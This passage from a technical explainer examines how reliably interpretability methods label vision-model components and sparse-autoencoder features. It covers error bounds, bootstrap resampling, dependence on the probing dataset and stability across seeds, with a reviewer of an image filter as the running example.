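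The added labels helped because many features did not correspond to a diagnosis. One responded to images with dense hair. For another, several methods produced the label "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the picture was taken. The weakly activating images were taken with the same technique, so this label could not explain the difference in activation. Only the contrastive method produced "longitudinal nail streaks".

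A reviewer of a nudity filter would face similar difficulties. The images are unlike those in ImageNet, public image generators may block requests for them, and a vocabulary limited to the filter's own categories would hide components that respond to lighting or camera angle. The reviewer would need real test images and an image-text model that describes such material accurately. The reviewer should check that model against human ratings of the same images before relying on its correlations.

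### Finding out why a label failed

A low score doesn't show whether the labelling method chose bad words or the component has no describable pattern. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for telling these two cases apart. They tested it on 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9b, a language model, so the results may not carry over to vision.

The tool shows each feature with labels from three language models and three scores per label. An expert first looks for pairs of features that divide one concept arbitrarily. In one pair, one feature responded to words starting with "sta" except "state", and the other responded only to "state". The label for the "state" feature looked correct until the expert compared the two features. Next, the expert decides whether a feature's labels fit its examples. If they don't, the expert decides whether the labels missed a spelling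 pattern, missed a context pattern, or could not have succeeded because the feature has no coherent pattern.

Three experts each judged some features by hand, and a classifier extended their decisions to the rest. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had labelled with help from a language model and which therefore partly reflects that researcher's opinion. They used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, which gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. Automatic rules based on the scores reached 0.36, single experts' extended decisions 0.37 to 0.41, and the three experts' combined 0.62. The experts' manual decisions alone scored 0.60 to 0.65, so the weak point was the automatic extension.

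The automatic rules identified only 10% of the features with no coherent pattern and classified 58% of them as well explained, while the experts identified 67% to 87% in their sessions. Rewording the label doesn't help with such a feature, and a reviewer who keeps searching for a label may eventually find one that passes a weak test by luck.

The order in which reviewers see the evidence also matters. One expert read the phrases on which the language models agreed before looking at the examples, and later reversed three decisions. The two who looked at the examples first did not have this problem. A reviewer of an image filter should likewise study a component's images, including some with moderate activations, before reading its label.

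## Does a component keep its label when the images, vocabulary or tools change?

A labelling method scores its candidate words on a limited set of images. Other images would give slightly different scores, so the highest-scoring word might change even though the model hasn't. Retraining a sparse autoencoder is a separate problem, because if the new one learns different features, researchers have to redo the labelling, as *Position* (2025) points out.

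### How far off can a score be?

Yan and colleagues calculated how much the choice of images can distort a label's score. They treated the probing dataset as a random sample from a larger population of images, and defined the error as the difference between the label's score on the sample and its score on the population.

The simplest case is accuracy. Each image counts as 1 if the label is right about whether the component fires and 0 if it is wrong, so the accuracy on n images is an average of n ones and zeros. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to be from its true value:

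P(error ≥ r) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nr²)

If we accept a risk δ of a larger error, we can set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for r:

r = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For 50,000 images and a risk of 5%, the bound r is 0.006, but this holds only for one label chosen in advance. A labelling method scores thousands of words and picks the one with the highest score, so it tends to pick words whose scores are too high by chance. The bound therefore has to hold for every word at once.

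The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If the vocabulary has |C| words and each has a risk of at most δ/|C|, the total risk is therefore at most δ. Replacing δ with δ/|C| gives

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) )

With 20,000 words, ln(2|C|/δ) = ln(800,000) ≈ 13.6, so r ≈ √(13.6/100,000) ≈ 0.012. We can be 95% confident that every word's accuracy on the sample is within 0.012 of its true accuracy. The word that scores highest on the sample may be overrated by that much, and the word with the highest true accuracy may be underrated by as much, so the chosen word's true accuracy is at most about 0.023 below the best.

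Scoring 20,000 words instead of one only doubles the error r, because r depends on the logarithm of the number of words. To halve r, a reviewer needs four times as many images.

### Why a small error in accuracy is not enough

An error of 0.012 can hide which label is better when a concept is rare, because the labels' accuracies barely differ. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, a component fires for 5% of all images and for 90% of the 0.1% that contain a particular concept. The concept's label is right on 95.08% of images, while a label that matched no images would be right on 95%, a difference of 0.0008. The bound would require about 42 million images to guarantee that the better label scores higher.

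Recall easily distinguishes the two labels (0.90 against 0), but it depends only on the images that contain the concept, and a dataset of 50,000 has 50 of them. With n = 50, the formula gives an error of up to 0.37, so a measured recall of 0.90 could mean a true recall of 0.53. The table shows the same calculation for other scores.

| Score | Images that count | True score of the rare label | Possible error |
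|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | all 50,000 | 0.951 | 0.012 |
| Precision | 2,500 that make the component fire | 0.018 | 0.052 |
| IoU | 2,505 with a firing, the concept or both | 0.018 | 0.052 |
| Recall | 50 with the concept | 0.90 | 0.37 |

For precision and IoU, the possible error is larger than the score. AUC has almost the same error bound as recall here. These figures follow Yan and colleagues' derivation, which uses image counts. Their overview of the formulas uses shares of the dataset instead, which would give much larger errors.

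The bound is a worst case, and most errors are much smaller. For one concept with a true recall of 0.90 and 50 images, the standard error is about 0.04. The simulations confirmed the general pattern. For the rare concept, recall and the AUC varied much more between samples than precision and IoU, and accuracy varied least. The AUC converged better on the output components of a real classifier than in the simulation, perhaps because these components separate their own class from the others well.

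The bound also assumes that the record of where each concept appears is correct. If CLIP labels onions as skin, more images will only make the wrong score more precise. Yan and colleagues found no convenient formula for continuous scores such as CLIP-Dissect's, but in their experiments the error of a simpler version also shrank roughly with the square root of the number of images.

They show the effect on real labels by running CLIP-Dissect on channels of a ResNet-50 with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 images. One channel was labelled "merchandising" with 100 images, "slogan" with 1,000, and "signage" in the two larger runs. Another was labelled "sculpture", then "reptiles", then "python" in the two larger runs. The 100-image labels provide little information about the channels, because CLIP-Dissect's score uses the 100 highest activations by default, which in that run covers the whole dataset.

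### Repeating the labelling on resampled images

To measure how much a particular component's label varies, Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique that repeats an analysis on random resamples of the data. Their procedure works with any labelling method that uses a probing dataset:

1. The program draws images at random from the probing dataset until it has a new dataset of the same size. It may draw an image more than once, and on average it misses about 37% of the originals.
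2. It runs the labelling method on the new dataset and records the label.
3. It repeats both steps 100 times and counts how often each label wins.
4. It puts the most frequent label into a set, then the next most frequent, until the labels in the set account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

Suppose the runs give "signage" 62 times, "slogan" 25 times, "merchandising" 9 times and other words 4 times. The set contains the first three labels, which account for 96 of the 100 runs. A reviewer who reports this set with its counts gives the company a much better idea of what to expect from a rerun than one who reports only "signage".

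Yan and colleagues compared CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection on a ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network. The table shows how often a component's most common label recurred and how many labels it took to cover 90% of the runs, both averaged over components.

| Model | CLIP-Dissect, commonest label | CLIP-Dissect, labels in set | Network Dissection, commonest label | Network Dissection, labels in set |
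|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 3.11 | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 5.93 | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 5.61 | 27.8% | 6.99 |

Even if a component's most common label appears in 66.9% of runs, two randomly chosen runs give the same word only 45% to 56% of the time. Two analysts using the same model and method could therefore get differently worded labels for about half of such components.

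Neither method is always more stable. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection benefits from using information about where in the image a channel activates, but it also uses this information on ConvNeXt, where its labels varied most. To apply the method to the vision transformer, they had to turn the values for the image patches back into a map. A reviewer should therefore measure stability on the filter itself rather than rely on a figure from another model.

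The procedure takes little compute for CLIP-Dissect because the models process each image only once. On ConvNeXt, 100 runs with Broden's 1,198 concepts added about 30% to the running time. With 20,000 words, the resampling took longer than processing the images, but the whole analysis took about ten minutes.

### How likely is the set to contain the right label?

Yan and colleagues also prove a theorem about how often the set misses the right concept. If the set accounts for 95 of 100 runs, a concept outside it can have won at most five. Even if each run independently had only a 10% chance of finding the right concept, the set would miss it only about 6% of the time, because the right concept would rarely win so few runs.

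The terms p and 1 − p are swapped between the theorem's formula and the one in its proof, so a reviewer should check either formula before copying it. The assumptions are a bigger problem than this misprint.

One assumption is that the vocabulary contains the right concept, because repeated runs cannot add a missing concept to the set of labels. A polysemantic component may not have a single right concept.

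The right concept must also beat every other by some margin Δ on the whole population. For accuracy, with 50,000 images and 20,000 words, the margin determines p as follows:

p = 40,000 · exp(−25,000 · Δ²)

If the margin is 0.03, p is below 0.00001. If the margin is 0.02, the upper bound on p is 1.8, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Nobody knows the true margin for a real component, and between near-synonyms such as "bus" and "autobus" it is close to zero.

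The calculation also treats the runs as independent, although they all resample one dataset. Suppose one in ten possible datasets is misleading because its few pictures of onions happen to activate the component weakly, so nearly every resample produces the label "skin". The set of labels will then miss "onion" one time in ten, however many runs the reviewer adds. With p = 0.1 and independent runs, the risk would be practically zero.

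A reviewer could get closer to independence by splitting a large collection into separate parts and labelling the component on each, but ten parts of 5,000 images would each have about three times the possible error of the full 50,000. Without such a split, the 95% is only the share of runs that the set covers, not the probability that the set contains the right label.

### Photographs from another source

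Resampling can't show how a label would change with photographs from another source. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) had already tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They ran Network Dissection twice on the same scene-classification network, once with ADE20k (about 20,000 images) and once with Pascal (about 10,000), both parts of Broden. Of the 123 channels that passed the usual IoU cutoff of 0.04 in both runs, 60 received very different labels according to the paper's main text, or 69 according to its appendix.

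| Label with ADE20k | IoU | Label with Pascal | IoU | How the labels are related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| autobus | 0.067 | bus | 0.200 | synonyms |
| plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 | one is narrower |
| runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 | often in the same picture |
| pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 | unrelated |
| tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 | unrelated |

Ramaswamy and colleagues count "runway" and "airplane" as similar. A reviewer might disagree, because only "runway" predicts that the channel fires for an empty runway. By that stricter standard, more than 69 of the labels changed.

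Part of the explanation is that the two collections show different things. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. The collections also have different lists of concepts, so the experiment changed the images and the vocabulary together, and we can't separate their effects.

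The channels could also be polysemantic, with each dataset revealing one of their meanings. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this explanation because only 7 of the 69 channels exceeded the cutoff for both of their labels, but this check is not conclusive. Network Dissection always takes the highest 0.5% of positions in a dataset. If the dataset has few pool tables, the firing region will consist mostly of weaker responses to other things, so a channel that responds to pool tables could still miss the cutoff for that label. The two labels may even describe one pattern. Pool tables and horses both stand on four legs, and another channel's labels were "chair" and "horse". A reviewer could test this guess with pictures of other four-legged things.

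The choice of images matters just as much when a reviewer starts with a concept and searches for a matching direction. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this for 32 concepts using TCAV, which trains a simple classifier on the model's activations and uses its weights as the direction. The directions detected their concepts well, with an average AUC above 0.85. But when they found directions for the same concept using two image datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, the average cosine between the two was below 0.1. Two reviewers searching for a "skin" direction could therefore end up with almost unrelated components if they used different datasets.

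Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using probing images that resemble the model's training data, and describe a way to measure the match. They retrained only the network's last layer on the probing images, with the original network's answers as the target. The retrained network agreed with the original on 75.7% of ADE20k's images and 63.7% of Pascal's, so ADE20k is the better choice for this network. A reviewer could compare candidate datasets for a filter in the same way before labelling anything.

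Slightly distorting the images may matter less than changing their source. In *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) added noise and other distortions to images for ten channels of a CLIP model, and the channels' interpretability scores and ranking remained stable. But Bocini chose highly selective channels and fixed their concepts in advance, so the test doesn't show whether a labelling method would produce the same labels again.

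### Other words and other tools

CLIP-Dissect lets users change the vocabulary without changing the images. In Oikarinen and Weng's test on output components, the average similarity between label and class name was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 common words, 0.47 with 10,000 and 0.53 with their usual 20,000. It rose to 0.97 when the list consisted of the class names. Replacing ImageNet's images with Broden's, while keeping the 20,000 words, lowered the average from 0.53 to 0.39. Adding Broden's images to ImageNet's left it almost unchanged at 0.52, although a steady average can hide changes to individual labels.

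The jump to 0.97 shows how much a method can gain from having the right words on its list. Nobody knows the right words for a filter's inner components, but a reviewer can at least run the method with several lists and check whether the labels still describe the same thing.

Labels can also change without a large drop in their test scores, so a reviewer who saw only the scores would hardly notice. Zaigrajew and colleagues cut LINE's starting vocabulary from 1,000 class names to a random 100, and the average AUC fell by at most 0.06 on any model. With the full list, about three-quarters of the labels were class names, and the cut removed nine in ten of those names. Unless the language model proposed the same words again, roughly two-thirds of the labels must have changed.

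The model that connects images with words can change too. Oikarinen and Weng designed CLIP-Dissect so that users can replace CLIP with a newer model of the same kind, and they expect this to improve the labels, which means changing some of them. When "onion" scores only 0.01 higher than "skin" in cosine similarity, a slight difference in the new model can reverse their order. There is little evidence on how often this happens. In the nearest comparison, La Rosa and Gilpin tried several segmentation models in their method. The overall results were comparable, but two models that outline the same region may name it at different levels of detail, such as "bird" and "sparrow". A company that updates its tools between two audits could therefore report new labels for an unchanged filter.

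Changing the whole labelling method can have a larger effect. Zaigrajew and colleagues list the labels that LINE, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT gave to randomly selected components. The four examples below range from full agreement to none. The number after each label is its AUC on generated images.

| LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|
| turtle (1.00) | turtle (1.00) | turtle (1.00) |
| hen (0.96) | chicken (0.95) | leporid, a hare or rabbit (0.84) |
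| geyser (0.99) | fountains (0.99) | pot (0.52) |
| peacock (0.99) | buttons (0.86) | toy dog (0.60) |

The methods also use different vocabularies, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring, but it does suggest how a reviewer might interpret a disagreement. "Geyser" and "fountains" both describe water shooting upwards, and "pot" has a score close to chance, so the reviewer can drop it. "Peacock" and "buttons" look unrelated, but LINE's second choice for that component was "bottlecap". The component may respond to small, round, shiny things, including the spots on a peacock's tail, in which case each label names only one example of the pattern.

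### Random choices in generated labels

Two runs of LINE can differ even if the images and tools stay the same, because its language model samples words at random. Always picking the most likely word would avoid this randomness, but Zaigrajew and colleagues found that the model then tended to keep proposing the same concepts. LINE processes components in batches of 50, and changing the order of concepts within a batch can also affect the sampling.

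Zaigrajew and colleagues expect the differences to be marginal, but they don't report how often two runs give a component the same label. LINE averaged 381 to 534 seconds per component, depending on the model, so measuring this over 100 runs would take 11 to 15 hours for a single component. Image generation accounts for 88% of the time, and a reviewer could save much of it by storing the images for concepts that recur.

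In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repeating the procedure for language models. They studied about 250 sparse-autoencoder features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. One language model explained each feature from a sample of texts that activate it, and another tested the explanation. In the most stable of their four tests, the second model used the explanation to guess which texts activate the feature.

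Stability was tested by changing one part of the procedure at a time and calculating the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means that repeating the test changes nothing, and van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor.

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.15 | 0.41 |
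| Random draw of example texts | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Rewording an explanation made little difference to this test, but drawing new examples from the same collection changed individual features' scores almost completely. In three of the four tests, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, or less. The average score over all features hardly changed, so a paper that reports only averages would not reveal this instability.

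The explanations stayed similar in meaning throughout, according to two automatic measures of text similarity. Much of the instability seems to come from the test examples, which is encouraging for labels. But the measures may be too coarse to detect a difference that matters. The study concerns text, so its numbers may not apply to images. A reviewer of an image filter could still use its approach of repeating both the labelling and the test and keeping each component's results separate.

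### The same word or the same meaning?

Yan and colleagues count two runs as agreeing only if they give exactly the same word, so "autobus" is as much a mismatch with "bus" as "horse" is. Suppose 100 runs label a component "bus" 40 times, "autobus" 35 times and "horse" 25 times. The most common label appears in only 40% of the runs, but 75% give a word that means bus, and only the 25% that give "horse" really disagree. Percentages based on exact matching, like those for CLIP-Dissect, may therefore make the labels look less stable than their meanings are.

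Labels can be embedded with a text encoder and treated as equivalent if their cosine similarity is high, but the right cutoff depends on the encoder. When Oikarinen and Weng compared labels with the true class names, CLIP-Dissect's labels had an average similarity of 0.79 using CLIP's text encoder and 0.53 using a general sentence encoder. MILAN's labels averaged 0.71 and 0.28. With a cutoff of 0.7, a label with MILAN's average score would count as right using CLIP's encoder and wrong using the sentence encoder.

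Similar labels can also lead to different predictions. "Bare skin" and "nudity" are close in meaning, but a close-up of a hand fits only the first. This may be the most important difference for a reviewer who wants to know why a filter blocked a harmless picture.

It is more direct to compare the images that the labels match. A model such as SigLIP can mark the images that fit each label, and the reviewer can compute the intersection over union (IoU) of the two groups. If "bus" fits 50 images, "autobus" fits 48 and 47 fit both, the IoU is 47/51, or 0.92, and the labels are interchangeable for practical purposes. If "horse" fits 50 images and only one of them also fits "bus", the IoU is 1/99, or 0.01, and the meaning has changed.

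This measure also depends on the images. In a collection where every airplane stands on a runway and every runway has an airplane on it, "runway" and "airplane" fit the same pictures and look like synonyms. The reviewer needs pictures of empty runways and of airplanes in the air to tell the two labels apart.

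## Are the components themselves stable enough to be labelled?

The reruns in the previous section used the same components each time. But a component may be polysemantic, in which case no single word describes it, or it may disappear when someone retrains the model or the sparse autoencoder that supplies the features.

### Components with several meanings

Suppose a polysemantic component fires for 100 pictures, 60 of onions and 40 of sailing boats. The label "onion" describes only the first 60. If the component fires for a blocked picture of a harbour, a reviewer who trusts the label will look for something onion-like in it. A reviewer could predict almost nothing from a label broad enough to cover both, such as "object".

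The usual explanation is superposition, which *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes as a kind of compression. A layer with 500 neurons can represent more than 500 things if each thing has its own direction (a particular mixture of neurons) instead of its own neuron. More than 500 directions can't all be at right angles to each other, and a single neuron contributes to several of them.

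Besides the cluster measure described earlier, Dreyer and colleagues use clarity, the average similarity of a component's image crops:

clarity = sum of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all pairs of crops / number of pairs

Here vᵢ is the embedding of crop i. If a component's crops show 15 onions and 15 boats, and the onion embeddings are at right angles to the boat embeddings, its clarity is 0.48. Clarity is also 0.48 if every pair of the 30 crops has a cosine of 0.48, perhaps because the backgrounds are cluttered. The cluster measure distinguishes the two cases, giving a polysemanticity of 1 for the onions and boats and 0.07 for the cluttered crops. When people counted the themes in sets of 20 crops, their answers agreed better with the cluster measure than with clarity.

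Among networks trained on ImageNet, ResNets had clearer components than vision transformers. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to ReLU, which vision transformers often lack. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which makes it easier to link a high activation to one pattern in the input. The less clear components of vision transformers are a problem for reviewers because many filters contain CLIP's image encoder, which is often a vision transformer. The narrow ResNet-18 was more polysemantic than wider ResNets, probably because fewer neurons had to represent as many things. Developers have some influence over clarity, since penalising large activations during training made components clearer and less polysemantic in almost every case Dreyer and colleagues tested.

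The share of components that a single label can describe may be small. Only about 20% met FALCON's conditions, although the other 80% are not necessarily polysemantic.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates meanings

If the model stores meanings as directions, a reviewer could label the directions instead of the neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to find them. It takes the layer's activations as a vector x and computes

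zₖ = max(0, wₖ · (x − b) + βₖ)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each feature k has a direction dₖ and an activation zₖ, which is zero for most features on any one input. The vector wₖ and the number βₖ determine when the feature fires, b is a constant vector, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. Training adjusts all of these except x to minimise

|x − x̂|² + α (z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises many or large activations. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k highest activations.

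Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three features, whose directions are (0.8, 0.6) for onions, (0.8, −0.6) for boats and (0, 1) for cats. The first neuron is polysemantic because it responds equally to onions and boats. An onion photograph produces x = (1.6, 1.2). If b and every βₖ are zero and each wₖ equals dₖ, the onion, boat and cat activations are 2, 0.56 and 1.2. A TopK autoencoder with k = 1 keeps only the onion feature and reconstructs x exactly, since 2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.6, 1.2).

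Training a sparse autoencoder rewards only accurate reconstruction with few active features. Researchers hope the autoencoder will learn one feature for each thing that recurs in the data, but training does not test whether a person could name the features.

In September 2026 Chiaburu and colleagues tested this on vision models. They trained three types of autoencoder on three image encoders and three datasets, for 27 combinations. For each feature they selected, they divided images that strongly activated it into 16 squares and used a model to caption each square. They gave a language model the captions and activations from five images, and it generated a label. The language model then used the label to predict the activations on ten other images. The feature's explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

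The autoencoders' reconstructions accounted for 89% to 99% of the variation in the activations, but the average explanation score ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. The table averages the nine combinations for each type. The monosemanticity score measures how similar a feature's activating images are. Matching pursuit picks features one after another.

| Type of autoencoder | Features active at once | Explanation score | Monosemanticity score |
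|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.35 | 0.006 |

The matching pursuit autoencoder scores best on one measure of interpretability and worst on the other, so a reviewer can't choose an autoencoder by a single score. The first two types were barely sparse, which may have made their features harder to explain.

The explanation score depends on the captions as well as the features. A caption may omit the detail that activates a feature, and a grid square may cut an object in half. In a survey using 14 images, the language model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62, but with so few images the true correlation could be between about 0.13 and 0.87. A low score also doesn't show that the features are harder to explain than the original neurons, because that comparison requires running the same test on the neurons.

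### Another seed, other features

Training starts from random numbers, so a different random seed can lead the autoencoder to different features. Most of the detailed evidence comes from language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same texts in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired the features of the two autoencoders to maximise the average cosine between partners, once using the directions dₖ and once using the vectors wₖ. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case.

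By this definition, 42% of the features were shared in Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% in the much larger Llama 3 8B, whose autoencoder had 131,000 features. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an average run's features had no counterpart in any other run. Many of these had good explanations, including one that responded to definite articles and similar words in legal texts, whose explanation scored 0.91 out of 1. A feature can therefore have a faithful label and still be missing from the next autoencoder. If a reviewer finds a "bare skin" feature in a filter and the company's own autoencoder has none, neither side has necessarily made a mistake.

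Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked what the missing features do. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, another language model, and found that a feature reappeared about 75% of the time on average. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the two studies used different models, autoencoder sizes and matching rules. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none.

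The stable features carried most of the useful signal. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing some of them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable features, a ratio meant to compensate for how seldom unstable features fire. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

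Unstable features can still carry information, because two autoencoders can describe the same region of the activation space with different directions. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). Either set can represent every point in the space, but no cosine between the sets exceeds 0.67, so all three features would count as missing. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different GPT-2 runs occupied largely the same subspace. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked nearly as well in another. A reviewer who can't reproduce one feature might therefore still reproduce what a group of features represents together, although a group is harder to name.

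Feature stability also depends on the autoencoder's settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders on a small language model with three seeds. With 64 active features, 64% of all features were stable across seeds. With 128 this fell to 56%, and with 256 to 3%. Part of the last drop came from features that almost never fired, but only about 16% of the others were stable.

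Lim and colleagues also predicted stability from a single run. Their classifier used six simple statistics and ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lay to its ten nearest neighbours. Features with closer neighbours were more stable, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. The method would save a reviewer several training runs if it also worked for vision models, but Lim and colleagues tested it only on language models.

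### Does the matching feature do the same thing in a vision model?

Two features can have similar directions but fire on different parts of an image. When a reviewer removes a feature to see whether the filter's verdict changes, the effect of the removal matters more than the feature's direction. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li measured this effect in November 2026 on two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP.

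Li trained five autoencoders with different seeds in each of three settings and sampled 128 features from each. For every sampled feature, Li subtracted its contribution, zₖdₖ, from the layer's activations, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the encoder's output. Li then did the same with the matching feature from another seed and computed

error = Σ |second change − first change|² / Σ |first change|²

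where the sums run over 500 test images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. This is fairly lenient, since a matching feature with only half the effect, in the same direction, would still pass.

| Encoder and layer | Features in the autoencoder | Average number active per patch | Pairs that pass | Features that pass with all four other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
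| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

These matches are far better than chance, since none of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners. But in the worst setting, a reviewer who removed a randomly chosen feature would have only about a one-in-eight chance of getting nearly the same effect by removing its match. The size of the autoencoder seems to make a large difference, because only 41% of pairs passed in a preliminary run on layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 features. Settings with more active features had fewer reproducible ones, as in Lim and colleagues' language models, but the layer or the encoder also differed between these settings.

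In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with cosines above 0.7 for both dₖ and wₖ still failed. Comparing what the two features add at the layer itself is a better check than cosine similarity. It takes about a hundredth of a second per pair and gave the wrong answer for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A reviewer could use it to screen features and run the full test only on those that matter to a disputed verdict.

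Li also checked whether matching features keep their names. Li named a feature after an object category if that category's outlines covered at least half of the feature's activation, which left more than nine in ten features without a name. Among the 231 pairs in which both features had a name, the names agreed in 230, including 29 of the 30 named pairs that failed the removal test. The sample is too small and selective to show that labels are stable in general, as Li recognises, but it shows that two features can have the same name and different effects. A reviewer who finds a feature named "person" in both autoencoders still has to test what each one does.

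### Stability from a shared starting point

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to make vision autoencoders more stable. Ordinary autoencoders can place their directions anywhere, but an archetypal one must build each direction as a weighted average of typical activation vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Fel and colleagues used 32,000 such vectors, the centres of clusters in the training data. A relaxed version lets each direction move slightly away from its average.

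On DINOv2, the average cosine between matching features was 0.54 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder and 0.93 for the relaxed archetypal one, with almost equally good reconstruction. Fel and colleagues interpret the lower figure, as a first approximation, to mean that half of the concepts survive retraining. But the average could be the same if most features had a mediocre match.

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) disputed the reason for the improvement. In the original experiment, all runs of the archetypal autoencoder began with the same directions, the cluster centres, so the distance between runs was zero before training. The runs of the ordinary autoencoder began with different random directions. Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary autoencoder the same shared start and repeated the comparison on DINOv2. Distance in the table is 1 minus the average cosine between matching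 features.

| Autoencoder | Starting directions | Distance between runs | Variation reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | random | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal | shared | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| Ordinary | shared | 0.068 | 57.0% |

With the shared start, the ordinary autoencoder was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed the activations better. Brzozowski and Chung also tested both types from random starts, but only on a language model. The ordinary runs converged to a distance of about 0.17 and the archetypal runs to about 0.35, so the constraint seemed to slow convergence.

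Brzozowski and Chung's second objection is that if all activation vectors share a large common part, any two directions near them will have a high cosine. The cluster centres for DINOv2 had an average cosine of 0.30, which fell to about zero when they subtracted the mean. Fel and colleagues describe a step that would have removed this common part, but Brzozowski and Chung did not find it in the public code.

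The vision experiment used only pictures of rabbits and one group of settings, so it doesn't rule out a benefit with other images or settings. It also doesn't challenge Fel and colleagues' other results, such as the finding that archetypal directions more closely match those a classifier uses to recognise its classes. But it is strong evidence against treating the 0.93 as a sign that independent runs find the same features.

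A shared start is still useful in a review because, if the reviewer publishes the starting directions, the company can rerun the training and get nearly the same features to discuss. Agreement between the two runs would show only that the procedure is repeatable, since both began in the same place. To find out whether a feature depends on the starting point, the reviewer needs several independent starts. Working with GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues built new autoencoders from the features that recurred most often. After brief tuning, these reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary autoencoders. The same approach might work for an image filter, but it would miss a rare feature that caused the disputed block.

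### When the developer updates the model

Labels for channels don't depend on an autoencoder's seed, but they can become outdated when the developer trains a new version of the model. Dreyer and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. One had 90 rounds of training, and the other, ResNet50v2, had 600 and was more accurate.

Dreyer and colleagues found more specific components in ResNet50v2, which was trained for longer, and more components shared between classes in the first network. Channel 93 in the first network responds to a mop-like texture, and the network uses it to recognise both mops and Komondors, which are dogs with white, corded coats. ResNet50v2 has a component for the Komondor alone. Another channel in the first network responds to a spotted texture that helps the network recognise both burritos and German Shorthaired Pointers.

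The mop channel isn't necessarily polysemantic, since the corded white texture that mops and Komondors share is one visual pattern. "Mop-like texture" may be a good label for it, but the label doesn't carry over to the new network's Komondor component. The old channel number doesn't help find a counterpart either, because channel numbers have no common meaning across separately trained networks.

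An image filter could change in the same way. An early version might use one component for anything round and pale, including onions and breasts, while a later version has separate components for each. A reviewer's finding about the shared component would be correct for the version that blocked the onions but not for the one now in use. If an update leaves the image encoder frozen, the labels for its components still apply, though a retrained classifier may use those components differently.

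Dreyer and colleagues suggest a way to measure how much an update has changed a model. Each component is represented by a vector built from its top-activating images. For each component in the old model, the program finds the component in the new model with the highest cosine similarity, then averages these highest values. The score depends on the direction of the comparison. If the new model keeps every old component and adds many others, the score is high from old to new but can be much lower from new to old. For a review, the individual similarities are more useful than the average, because they show which labelled components have no close counterpart in the new model. Such a component has probably changed or disappeared, and the reviewer should repeat the analysis before applying the old finding to the new model.

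## What happened when labels were used to audit a model's decisions?

Even a faithful and stable label describes only what a component responds to. That response may have no effect on the model's decision, or it may make one answer more likely and another less likely.

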